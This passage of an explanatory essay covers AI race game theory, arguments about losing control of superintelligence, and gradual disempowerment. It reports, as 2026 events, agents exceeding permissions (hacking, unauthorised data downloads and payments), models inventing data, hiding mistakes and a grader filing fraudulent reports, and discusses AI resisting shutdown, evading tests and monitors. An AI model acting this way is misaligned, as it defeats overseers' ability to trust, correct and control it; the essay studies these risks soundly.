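Even the risk of catastrophe may not stop a race. Katzke and Futerman give an example. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they hold back. If they think Chinese dominance would be as bad as extinction, they will build it. By contrast, when the physicist Arthur Compton discussed whether the first atomic test might set the atmosphere alight, he said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk.

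Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, generalises the problem. Two players are racing, and one of them is about to deploy AGI. It is safe with probability *π* and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. The prize is worth *V*, the loser gets a share *S* of it, and deployment costs *I*. The payoffs are:

- Deploying first: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
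- Letting the rival deploy first: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe term, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares them. The difference is (1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I*, and a player deploys whenever this is positive, however large *D* is.

For example, let the prize be worth 50, deployment cost 10, the chance of safety be 80 per cent and the loser get nothing.

| Cost of catastrophe to each player | Deploying first | Rival deploys first | Nobody deploys |
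|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −10 | −40 | 0 |
| 2,000 | −370 | −400 | 0 |

In both rows, deploying first is better than coming second by 30, but it would be better still if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the suicide region. It runs from 12.5 to 62.5 when the catastrophe is a loss of 200, and from 12.5 to 512.5 when the loss is 2,000. The range widens because a worse catastrophe makes more races irrational but doesn't stop any of them.

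Tan's race differs from nuclear deterrence because waiting doesn't protect a side from the other side's mistake. Under nuclear deterrence, a country that doesn't launch its missiles can expect to survive, so the harm from a nuclear war counts only against launching, and the prospect of a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

Players who think they are more careful than their rivals have a further reason to hurry. If a player believes its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7, the advantage of deploying first rises from 30 to 50 when a catastrophe means a loss of 200, and to 230 when the loss is 2,000. Tan calls the extra amount the saviour premium. He finds the same reasoning in the reasons Amodei, Musk and Altman have given for building advanced AI themselves. Since every developer can think itself the careful one, fear of catastrophe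 may speed up all of them, so a limited disaster that convinced everyone of the danger might make the race faster.

This result depends on the rival being certain to deploy if we do not. Suppose the rival deploys with probability *q* if we wait, and that otherwise nobody deploys. In the top row, waiting is then worth −40*q*, which is better than deploying if *q* is below 25 per cent. In the bottom row, waiting is worth −400*q*, which is better than deploying if *q* is below 92.5 per cent. So a worse catastrophe does strongly deter deployment once waiting has even a modest chance of preventing the catastrophe.

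Tan considers ways to change the payoffs. One is to make a player who deploys an uncertified system forfeit a large deposit, which would make deploying less attractive. But a deposit big enough to remove the incentive completely would be twice the cost of the catastrophe to each player, and nobody could post that much if the catastrophe were the end of the world. Another is to share the prize. In the example with a cost of 200, guaranteeing the loser about 44 per cent of the prize would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for both players together.

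Inspections could calm the race early on by showing each side that the other was years away. Near the end, they might show the trailing side that it was about to lose for good, giving it a reason to deploy something unsafe at once. Tan would therefore combine inspections with a shared prize.

### How much danger is enough?

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, ask how great the danger must be before restraint makes sense. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and both lose *c* if either accelerates. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half.

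They find that the game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and a coordination game, with the same structure as the trust dilemma, if it is smaller. The left-hand side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating while its rival does not. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is one quarter, that gain is 20. The payoffs to one country are then:

| | Both hold back | Accelerate alone | Hold back alone | Both accelerate |
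|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***c* = 10** | 60 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| ***c* = 30** | 60 | 50 | 10 | 30 |

When *c* is 30, a country that trusts its rival to hold back should hold back too. Tan's model and Abraham and colleagues' model agree that a country will accelerate if its rival does, because it then incurs *c* whatever it does. The apparent conflict between them arises because Tan's model starts with a race already under way, while the other starts before any country has committed to one. The danger can therefore deter countries from starting a race even if it would not make them leave one.

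In the same example, if officials came to expect that people would keep partial control after a failure, *c* might fall from 30 to 10 and the prisoner's dilemma would return. If spying let the loser catch up quickly, *B* might rise from 20 to 70. The gain from accelerating alone would then fall to 7.5, and restraint would be possible even with *c* at 10. So although spying leaves a leader less time for safety, it also makes the lead less valuable.

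Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the danger the same way. If one thinks *c* is 10 and the other thinks it is 30, the first will accelerate regardless, and the second will follow because its rival has. One country's alarm is not enough to stop either from accelerating, so a worried government has a reason to share what it knows about the dangers with its rival.

Restraint can be easier when countries choose again in each round. Let *p* be the chance that a round passes without AGI. Even if accelerating alone would be the better choice in a single round, countries can keep holding back if ordinary, careful AI development has a high enough payoff in the meantime. With *c* at 10, its payoff per round would have to exceed that of accelerating alone by about 1.1 when *p* is 0.9, but by 10 when *p* is 0.5, so restraint gets harder as AGI comes nearer. Countries can also threaten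 to accelerate for good if the other does, which can support restraint even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. The threat works only if each can detect what the other is doing, and it fails if both know which round will be the last.

Restraint becomes stable once disaster is likely enough. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, a 10 per cent chance is enough if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent is enough if it is 99 times as bad. How bad it would be to lose to a rival does not affect this threshold, because that matters only when the rival is building too. The post is a reply to Hunter Ash, who thinks deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent, since a rival could build AGI in secret and win the moment it was switched on. The reply is right about the threshold,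 but it does not remove Ash's worry about secrecy, because each country still builds if it thinks the other is building.

Some models predict no restraint because they omit the risk of losing control of AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows capability and has no other effect on security in this model, so each state cuts it to the minimum. This may describe how some officials think, but a state that gave any weight to surviving its own AI systems would behave differently.

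Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, models sabotage between the United States and China. In his opening game, cooperation gives both countries the highest economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whether or not the rival sabotages it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope that the threat of sabotage would deter bids for dominance, whereas Root's players carry it out. He then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, and finds that each makes competition more intense and less stable. He finds conditions for cooperation only when he adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems. Abraham and colleagues are more hopeful about repeated play, perhaps because the countries in their model can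 punish each other only by accelerating.

### Governments are harder to model

None of these models measures how likely people are to lose control. Armstrong's *s*, Tan's *π* and RAND's *c* are inputs, and evidence for their values has to come from studying AI systems. The payoffs are also assumptions, and small changes to them can turn one game into another. The models show how the danger depends on a rival's behaviour, the length of a lead and the value of winning, but not which game the United States and China are playing.

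They all treat a country as one player with one set of interests, but an American president, a general and the head of an AI company may want different things. A reader of the blog post pointed out that someone who hopes superintelligence will let them escape ageing could have a strong personal reason to hurry. That person might race even if their country would do better to hold back.

Most of the models also require a definite moment when somebody reaches AGI and everyone else can tell. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warns that AGI's arrival may be neither discrete nor observable (CNAS, 2026). A threat to accelerate if the other side does is of little use when nobody can agree whether the other side has accelerated. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. Two governments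 could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead. In Armstrong's model, ignorance makes teams more careful, but real governments might instead assume the worst.

The most important shared assumption is that safety slows development. If careful developers were just as fast, perhaps because they had fewer accidents or because customers and regulators trusted them, nobody would gain by cutting precautions. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that small accidents caused by haste could lead to a public backlash and slow the hasty country down. Some safety work also helps developers sell their products, but a government that delays a powerful system until it understands how to control it still loses time.

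## Could the winner control what it had built?

The winner's chance of keeping control depends on how developers make AI systems, though models of an AI race take that chance as given. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute contrasts ordinary technology with AI, which he describes as "grown rather than designed". A toaster that does something unwanted has simply malfunctioned, and engineers who create a new aircraft learn more about how aircraft fly. AI developers instead train a system by adjusting its weights until its behaviour scores well, and they can do this without knowing how the result works.

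### How a system ends up with the wrong goal

Developers may ask for the wrong thing. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, a system tries many actions, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. The reward is a stand-in for what people want. Suppose the country with the automated food supply rewarded its system for low bread prices. Selling off the emergency grain reserve would lower prices and earn a high reward until the next bad harvest. More intelligence might not help. Rendall and colleagues point out that a system could recognise what its designers wanted and still follow the objective they gave it.

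In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspects that a faulty reward caused the incident. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his explanation that when an automated scoring program misses an agent's cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes similar cheating more likely.

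Even a well-chosen reward can teach the wrong goal, because many goals lead to the same behaviour in training. In one experiment that Rendall and colleagues cite, researchers trained an AI to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. It learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the AI often ignored it and ran to the end. It played as skilfully as before, but it had learned to reach the end of the level rather than to collect the coin.

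Developers may not be able to find such differences by testing. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced systems can often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result. A reassuring test result may therefore be weak evidence of how a system will act in a real crisis, especially one unlike anything in its training.

It is also unclear how obedient a system should be. ChatGPT refuses to help users mix a poison, and it would refuse an OpenAI employee too. Aguirre thinks this is arguably good but observes that a system that refuses orders is not fully under anyone's control. A government that wanted complete control would have to remove the refusals, and its system would then help the people in charge with anything they asked for.

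### Why power helps with almost any goal

A system with the wrong goal would be much less dangerous if people could always correct it. The main reason to expect a system to resist correction is that staying switched on and gaining money, computing power and influence are useful for almost any goal. Systems with very different final goals therefore have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, which researchers call instrumental convergence. Aguirre compares such systems to companies, which may want only profit but seek political power to weaken regulations.

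Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), explain why a misaligned AGI would probably gain power at people's expense. With some kinds of power, such as military power, one side's gain is the other's loss. People would also use their power to disable or correct the system, which gives it a reason to disempower them first. The argument requires only that the system be good at choosing actions that achieve its goal, not that it be conscious.

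In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith distinguishes power-seeking from an ordinary malfunction. A chemical spill may be hard to contain, but it does not try to escape the people cleaning it up, whereas a power-seeking agent would work against the people trying to contain it, perhaps with more intelligence than they have. Systems that don't seek power can also cause a great deal of harm, but that harm is limited by the power they already have.

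People often reply that operators could just turn the system off. Rendall and colleagues answer that a superintelligence would have a strong incentive to prevent this, and might copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to leave it running. Their answer assumes that the system is far more capable than its operators. It does not apply while people can still outwit the system, so it matters a great deal whether they discover a wrong goal during that time.

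An AI system may not pursue power even if power would be useful to it. Gaining power takes effort and invites opposition, and a system asked to book a flight has little to gain from seizing it. Bales therefore puts much weight on whether AI systems will have goals that span long periods and involve vast resources. But a government that wants to dominate its rivals has such a goal. Rendall and colleagues expect states to build their most powerful systems to expand their own influence. States that put less weight on power may lose ground to those that put more, in which case a race would favor the goals that make AI systems hardest to control.

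### Control Inversion

In *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre applied these ideas to the winner of an AI race. A tool gives power to its user, but he argues that AI will increasingly absorb power instead as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous.

He defines meaningful human control as people's ability to understand a system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. A government that could shut down its superintelligence but not understand it would lack this control, because it would not know when a shutdown was needed.

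Aguirre then considers a system whose goals conflict with its operators' goals. The operators would be competing for control with something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and he thinks any restrictions they started with would eventually fail. This part of the argument relies on instrumental convergence, so it is only as strong as the case for expecting such a system to seek power.

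Aguirre then supposes that the system is perfectly aligned. He asks us to imagine a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the speed of the company. While the chief executive sleeps for eight hours, the staff get through 400 hours, or ten ordinary working weeks. In Jack Clark's summary (*Import AI 435*, 2025), the staff mean well, but they find ways around an executive who is hardly ever available, and gradually move decisions to people who can make them in time. Clark, who works at Anthropic, found the analogy "quite persuasive".

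Aguirre also argues that the conditions in which companies are building AI make it harder to control. Competition leaves them less time for safety, businesses save money by delegating more to AI systems, and a system might spread beyond its developer's computers. He also expects AGI to improve itself into superintelligence faster than most people assume, leaving little time to develop controls. He concludes that whoever builds superintelligence first would not control it for long, if at all, so winning the race would only determine who introduced it.

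Speed alone is a weak reason to expect people to lose control. An ordinary computer does billions of calculations a second and still does what its owner wants. The slow executive struggles because the staff keep having to make decisions that no existing rule settles. Better rules and automatic checks could reduce the number of such decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people can have effective control without approving every action if they limit what a system may do, monitor it automatically and practise responding to failures. Aguirre could reply that any monitor fast enough to follow a superintelligence would itself be an advanced AI that somebody had to control. That is a serious problem, though a monitor with a narrow job might be easier to trust than the system it monitored.

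*Control Inversion* itself allows that controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory. Developers would have to increase its abilities gradually and prove mathematically that it had certain properties, for example that a human could shut it down. *Keep the Future Human* sets a similar standard for any autonomous system. Its developer should estimate the probability of failure as a number and justify the estimate, as engineers already do in other safety-critical industries. In 2025 Aguirre expected AI to make much longer proofs possible, and AI systems have since become extremely good at writing proofs that a computer can check. But such a proof covers only properties that somebody has managed to define, and "a human can shut it down" is much harder to define for a system that could talk the human out of it than for a simple program with an off switch.

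Aguirre thinks this path would require developers to reverse almost all their current priorities. His argument therefore seems stronger as a case against racing to superintelligence than as a case that superintelligence could never be controlled.

### Why MIRI expects extinction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, argues in *The Problem* (2024) that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. On this view, it makes no difference which country builds superintelligence.

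MIRI argues that AI progress will not stop near the human level. In three days, AlphaGo Zero went from no knowledge of the board game Go to beating any human player. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can add computing power far more easily than evolution can enlarge a brain. MIRI also claims that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, that those goals are very likely to be wrong, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.

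Few people who follow AI today would expect it to stop at the human level in every field, so the dispute is mainly about the other three claims. Each depends on the one before, so modest doubts about each combine into a larger doubt about the conclusion. Someone who gave each claim a 95 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the danger at 86 per cent, while someone who gave each 70 per cent would put it at 34 per cent. An estimate of 34 per cent would be good reason to reject MIRI's prediction, but it would still be a far greater danger than any government accepts from a power station.

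MIRI believes that governments could still avert the catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe applications.

### What AI agents did in 2026

Much of this reasoning is older than the systems it describes, but by late 2026 researchers could also study agents that broke rules outside the laboratory.

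OpenAI began publishing reports on its misbehaving agents in September and had published 19 by 16 October. The incidents took place between January and 6 October, most of them in May or June. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model being tested made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In both cases, the model's written reasoning included the question of whether it was acting ethically, and it went ahead anyway. Better explanations of the rules might not have prevented either case.

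Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) reports that a model OpenAI was training wrote notes for its own later use, telling itself to "feel no obligation to be subservient". This happened 27 times, which an OpenAI researcher called relatively infrequent but still a cause for concern. Other models invented data or wrote notes about hiding their mistakes.

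The delay in finding these cases matters as much as the behaviour. The four reports OpenAI added in mid-October all concerned events in June, and Forlini writes that the company did not know about three of them until August or September. Sometimes outside researchers found the behaviour first. They found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. People can't correct behaviour they haven't noticed, and a superintelligence could do far more in two months than these agents did.

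We cannot tell from the 19 reports how common such behaviour is, because OpenAI decides which cases to publish. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reported that OpenAI had sent more than 100 notifications of misaligned activity by 26 September. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, though an episode under investigation may not be serious.

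Another catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 24 incidents from public documents and leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Its compilers believe that most of the incidents happened in real use. Twenty-one of the 24 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from OpenAI. The difference probably has more to do with how much each company had published than with how its models behave. The compilers also found more than 100 solutions in which they judged that a model had cheated, and thought that models had probably made other attempts to cheat that failed.

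Agents can also influence one another. Forlini describes one of OpenAI's cases, in which agents used an internal software repository as a message board, reading and acting on each other's notes. A developer that tested agents one at a time could miss behaviour that appears only when they work together, as the billions of automated scientists in Aschenbrenner's superintelligence would.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *openai shares some alignment problems*, sees early forms of instrumental convergence in OpenAI's incidents because its agents got around restrictions to finish their tasks. That seems partly right. An agent that takes money or data because its task requires them is doing on a small scale what the theory predicts. But most of these agents sought something that would help with their immediate task. None of the cases described here shows an agent building up power over months for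 a distant goal, and people were able to stop the agents once they knew what was happening. It is still unknown whether a much more capable system would go further.

### Can anyone reason about superintelligence?

James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, also doubts that we can say much about superintelligence. He asks how anyone can "constructively define" something that we are assuming we cannot yet conceive of. If superintelligence just means something that can do anything, then it can escape any control, but only by definition.

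Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Before modern medicine, people could hardly have conceived of viruses, yet biological warfare became a real danger. This is a reason not to dismiss the risk, but it does not establish how large the risk is. Fearon's objection also counts against racing. If we cannot reason about superintelligence, we have no grounds for confidence that it would obey the country that built it, and Aschenbrenner's case for winning depends on that obedience.

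In 2023 Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence for power-seeking AI and concluded, in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that it was hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned power-seeking posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. At the time, much of the argument rested on theory and small experiments. Since the events of 2026, researchers no longer need to infer that AI systems will knowingly break rules to complete a task. Those events are much weaker evidence that AI systems will seek power on a large scale, and on that question her conclusion still seems about right.

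AI researchers were also divided in a 2023 survey. Of the 2,778 respondents, 40 per cent thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, according to Rendall and colleagues. The respondents gave AI an even chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many experts now expect AGI within a decade. The survey took place before the incidents of 2026, and a system can seek power without getting it. A single expert's estimates can vary too. MIRI quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton giving a 10 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years, and also saying that he actually thinks the existential risk is above 50 per cent.

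### Can oversight keep up?

A more practical objection is that developers learn from failures and could use each generation of AI to help supervise the next, so oversight might improve along with capability. There is some evidence for this. After its agents misbehaved inside the company, OpenAI built a new monitoring system and replayed a small set of those incidents. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It has also blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing.

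OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that his company was also slowing its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes. OpenAI paused one model's training for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. The two-week pause was much shorter than the six months that Aschenbrenner imagined, but it shows that a company in a race can stop for a while when it sees misalignment in its own models.

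The best reply to this optimism is that safeguards have mostly been introduced in response to failures that had already happened. Replaying known incidents can't show how a monitor would handle a new kind of misbehaviour. Monitors also need to see what a model is doing. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that short tests can miss behaviour that appears only over long periods, and that future models may learn to leave things out of the written reasoning that researchers inspect. The supervising AI may be unreliable too. In OpenAI's most recent case, on 6 October, one of the models the company uses to grade others tried to submit fraudulent reports on its findings.

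People can learn from a failure as long as they survive it and can still change the system afterwards. Both have been true of every incident so far. Supporters of gradual improvement expect warnings to keep arriving in time, while Aguirre and MIRI expect a system capable enough to hide its goals until nobody can correct it. A slower transition would make timely warnings more likely, because people would have longer to study each system before building a stronger one.

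Rendall and colleagues worry that if AGI seems well aligned, governments and companies will become complacent, much as decades without a nuclear war have led states to behave as if deterrence will never fail.

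## Could people lose control even if every AI did as it was told?

Suppose that developers solve these problems, and every AI system does what its user asks without hiding its goals or resisting correction. People could still lose control of their future through the slow replacement of human work and judgement that Kulveit and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument has six steps:

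1. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People influence them on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because economies, states and cultures all depend on human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
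4. Where an economy, state or culture already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
5. Economies, states and cultures affect one another, so a loss of human influence in one can cause losses in the others.
6. If people lose influence over all of them, they may become unable to command resources or change outcomes, and eventually unable to keep themselves alive.

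The first step is vague about how well today's institutions serve people, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that these institutions have produced atrocities. But the argument requires only that people currently have some influence they could lose.

### Why it matters to be needed

Voters who remove a government and shoppers who boycott a company are using explicit control. People also have implicit control, because those in power need them. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, whatever its ministers think of them. A general planning a coup needs soldiers to go along with it. Nobody has to organise this influence, and it is easy to overlook because every large society so far has had it.

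Explicit control often depends on implicit control. A strike works because the employer cannot easily replace the strikers, and a boycott works because shoppers have wages to spend elsewhere. If AI took over the work, people might keep the legal right to strike but gain nothing by using it.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that Western states have treated their people well for two or three centuries because they needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. Being needed does not guarantee good treatment, since slave owners needed their slaves. But Duvenaud claims that industrial economies and modern armies rewarded states for having educated and fairly free citizens, and that AI could end this reward.

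### The economy

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent pays for labour. Most of the economy is therefore people making things for other people. Customers can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and because the customers earn wages themselves. If AI did all this work, most of those wages would stop, and households would have much less say in what companies made.

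Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left others to people. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody has to know what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over that judgement as well. A company that waits for human managers to approve each purchase will be slower than a rival that does not. A company that employs people must also obey labour laws and pay social contributions, which have few equivalents for AI. People would have less reason to learn skills they expected AI to have soon, so employers would find fewer skilled people and automate sooner.

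Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, describe how people might lose control of a large firm. The firm first stops hiring junior staff. In the next recession it dismisses the ones it has, because AI already does their work. As the systems improve, it replaces managers and then directors, and eventually the board notices that the company would do better without a human chief executive. Drago and Laine call this last stage speculative, and they accept that unions, regulators and sceptical investors could slow the process. All of this could happen without anyone at the firm wanting people to lose control. Taking back control could also be expensive. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, imagines a board that overrules its AI and sees the share price plummet because the AI had the better strategy.

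### Culture

Ideas have always needed people to spread them. A harmful ideology can survive for a long time, but one that destroys its followers eventually has no one left to spread it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could remove this limit. If AI systems wrote, recommended and summarised most of what people read, and increasingly communicated with each other, an idea could spread because it was well suited to AI systems, regardless of its effect on people.

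Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The example is a little weak, since people spread Sydney themselves, presumably because they found it entertaining. But it does show that a pattern can last partly because models reproduce it easily.

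Obedient AI might also change what people want. An AI companion that is always patient and affectionate does exactly what its user asks, and some users may come to prefer it to other people without feeling they have lost anything.

### The state

States need citizens to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and apply the law. In an invented democracy, taxes on wages and household spending bring in 80 of every 100 crowns the government collects in a year. If half the workforce went on strike for a month, the treasury would lose roughly 3 of those 100 crowns and the trains would stop, so ministers would have good reason to negotiate. If they ordered the police to clear the strikers from the capital, some officers might refuse because they had friends in the crowd. In the benefits office, an official can accept a widow's late form because her husband has just died.

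Over the next twenty years, AI companies take over most of the country's production. Taxes on their profits now bring in 90 of every 100 crowns of revenue, and taxes on wages and household spending bring in the other 10. The same strike would cost the treasury less than half a crown in every 100 and stop very little. Police drones clear a square whenever a minister gives a lawful order. The benefits software rejects the widow's form because it missed the deadline parliament set. Crime has fallen, public services are faster, and every household receives a basic income.

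The country still holds elections, and a party wins one by promising to raise the basic income and bring back human police. The finance ministry's AI advises, honestly and correctly, that the tax needed to pay for this would drive the largest AI companies abroad and cut revenue by a third, so the new government keeps the old policies. Protests grow and parliament restricts them, with every AI system still doing what its users ask.

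Duvenaud similarly told Wiblin that a state that tolerated as much protest as today's states do would collapse if 30 or 40 per cent of people had time to block roads all day. He thinks competition would force any party to disempower the population, so he is not especially afraid of one bad party staying in power.

In the invented country, though, parliament could still raise the tax and accept the loss of revenue. The argument shows that a government would lose less by ignoring citizens than it does now, but not that every government would ignore them.

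### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine focus on why governments and companies invest in people. Educated workers produce more profit and pay more tax. Investing in people also makes a government more secure, because they can vote it out or rebel against it. They use the name "intelligence curse" for what happens when AI removes these reasons to invest.

The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse for their citizens than countries with varied economies. A ruler funded by oil has less need for good schools. AI could have a stronger effect than oil because it will not run out and could replace soldiers and officials as well as workers. Oil companies still need some workers, and governments have a reason to develop other industries because they know the oil will run out.

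People often reply that we will always want other people to do some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine answer that parents may still want human teachers, but the state will have less reason to pay for schools. A government might fund them anyway because its voters value education for its own sake. Norway has shared its oil wealth widely, helped by the strong democracy it had before it found oil, so the curse is not inevitable. But Drago and Laine doubt that many countries could copy Norway.

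Their account differs from *Gradual Disempowerment* in who gains power. They expect a few people to go on controlling the largest companies and states, at least for a while, and most other people to lose influence to them. Kulveit and colleagues think even those few could lose control of institutions too fast and complicated for them to direct.

### How a loss spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between the economy, the state and public opinion can do harm, although they might also let the state restrain the economy, or public opinion restrain both. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence both laws and public attitudes. Companies that profited from replacing people could do the same, and would grow richer and more influential if they succeeded.

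Even a successful remedy can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone a basic income. People can then buy what they need, so they regain some influence over the economy. But they now depend on the state for income, and the state has less reason to serve their interests because it no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. If the state also protected people from manipulative AI content, it would gain power over what they read. Giving voters more direct power over the state would leave it more exposed to whatever was shaping their opinions.

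Duvenaud adds that a basic income could set people against each other. People can earn money by making things without their neighbours losing any, but if everybody lives on a fixed pot of public money, one group can get more only if others get less. Each group then has a reason to argue that the others' way of life deserves less. He concedes that the pot might not be fixed, because people could campaign together for a larger one. These concerns don't make redistribution a mistake, since people without any income would have even less influence.

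### Losing the ability to judge

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a similar slow failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). AI that learns by trial and error gets very good at goals people can measure quickly, but improves much less at goals they can't. A police force that used AI to reduce complaints might end up hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining. Investors might spend growing company profits on trying to change the world, while advisers misled them about whether anything had changed.

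People could correct such measures for a time. Eventually the system would be too complicated for them to correct without more AI, which would need a measurable goal of its own. Christiano doesn't expect a definite moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would be getting richer for a while, and experts would reasonably disagree about whether the new order was worse than one run by shareholders and corrupt officials.

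Christiano attributes all this to a failure to make AI do what people intend, so his systems do as they are told only in a literal sense. He also describes a more violent outcome, in which some systems seek influence and many fail together during a war or other crisis, but this requires AI that disobeys. The slow failure he describes is still relevant here because a government that sets the wrong target can get a bad result from a perfectly obedient system.

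In a talk published as *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano expects very few people to understand the most important fields. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) suggests how governments could lose that understanding. News and recommendation systems draw attention to whatever is most alarming today. Ministers move money and staff to the latest emergency, and people who work on prevention leave. With fewer experts, the government delegates more decisions to AI, and its remaining experts get less practice.

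Sahoo models this with a simple equation. Let *C* be officials' ability to question and change what AI recommends, and let *D* be the share of decisions they delegate. Each year:

next year's *C* = this year's *C* × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09 if officials' skills go unused)

If a government delegates half its decisions to AI and its officials' skills go unused, it keeps about 25 per cent of its original ability after ten years. If the officials stay in practice, it keeps about 66 per cent. In Sahoo's simulations, the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, and procedures such as a formal right to challenge decisions only delay this to 25 to 35 years.

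These dates deserve little weight, because Sahoo chose the rates and the point of no return. The equation also leaves out hiring and training, so any steady delegation will eventually take *C* below any threshold. But the mechanism is plausible, and it adds to the case made by Kulveit and colleagues because a right to challenge decisions is little use if nobody can tell when they are wrong.

People in this position would also be less likely to catch a disobedient AI. Duvenaud thinks that in the most likely future, people lose some control gradually and then either fail at alignment or face a faster takeover. He puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain about how likely the various kinds of gradual disempowerment are.

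### Wouldn't people notice?

Even if people lost control slowly, they might not object in time, because the early stages might be pleasant. Duvenaud expects goods and services to become much cheaper, perhaps for a long time. Wages might rise too. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. By the time most people had a strong personal reason to object, they would already have lost much of their bargaining power.

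People may also notice that they are losing control and still be unable to prevent it. Duvenaud expects politicians to promise human oversight at every election and then find that they cannot afford to provide it. Wiblin questioned this, because unemployed people would have more time than ever to campaign, and AI to help them. Duvenaud replied that this was exactly why governments would restrict their freedom. That reply would be strong if governments had already automated the police, but weaker while they still needed human officers.

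People therefore seem more likely to act too late than to fail to notice the problem, since some have already noticed it. Workers, for example, have much more to offer in negotiations while their employers still need them.

### Wouldn't honest AI advisers help?

Another hopeful objection listed by 80,000 Hours is that advanced AI would help us solve this problem if we survived the other dangers. For example, an honest AI adviser could warn a government that it was losing the staff it would need to change course.

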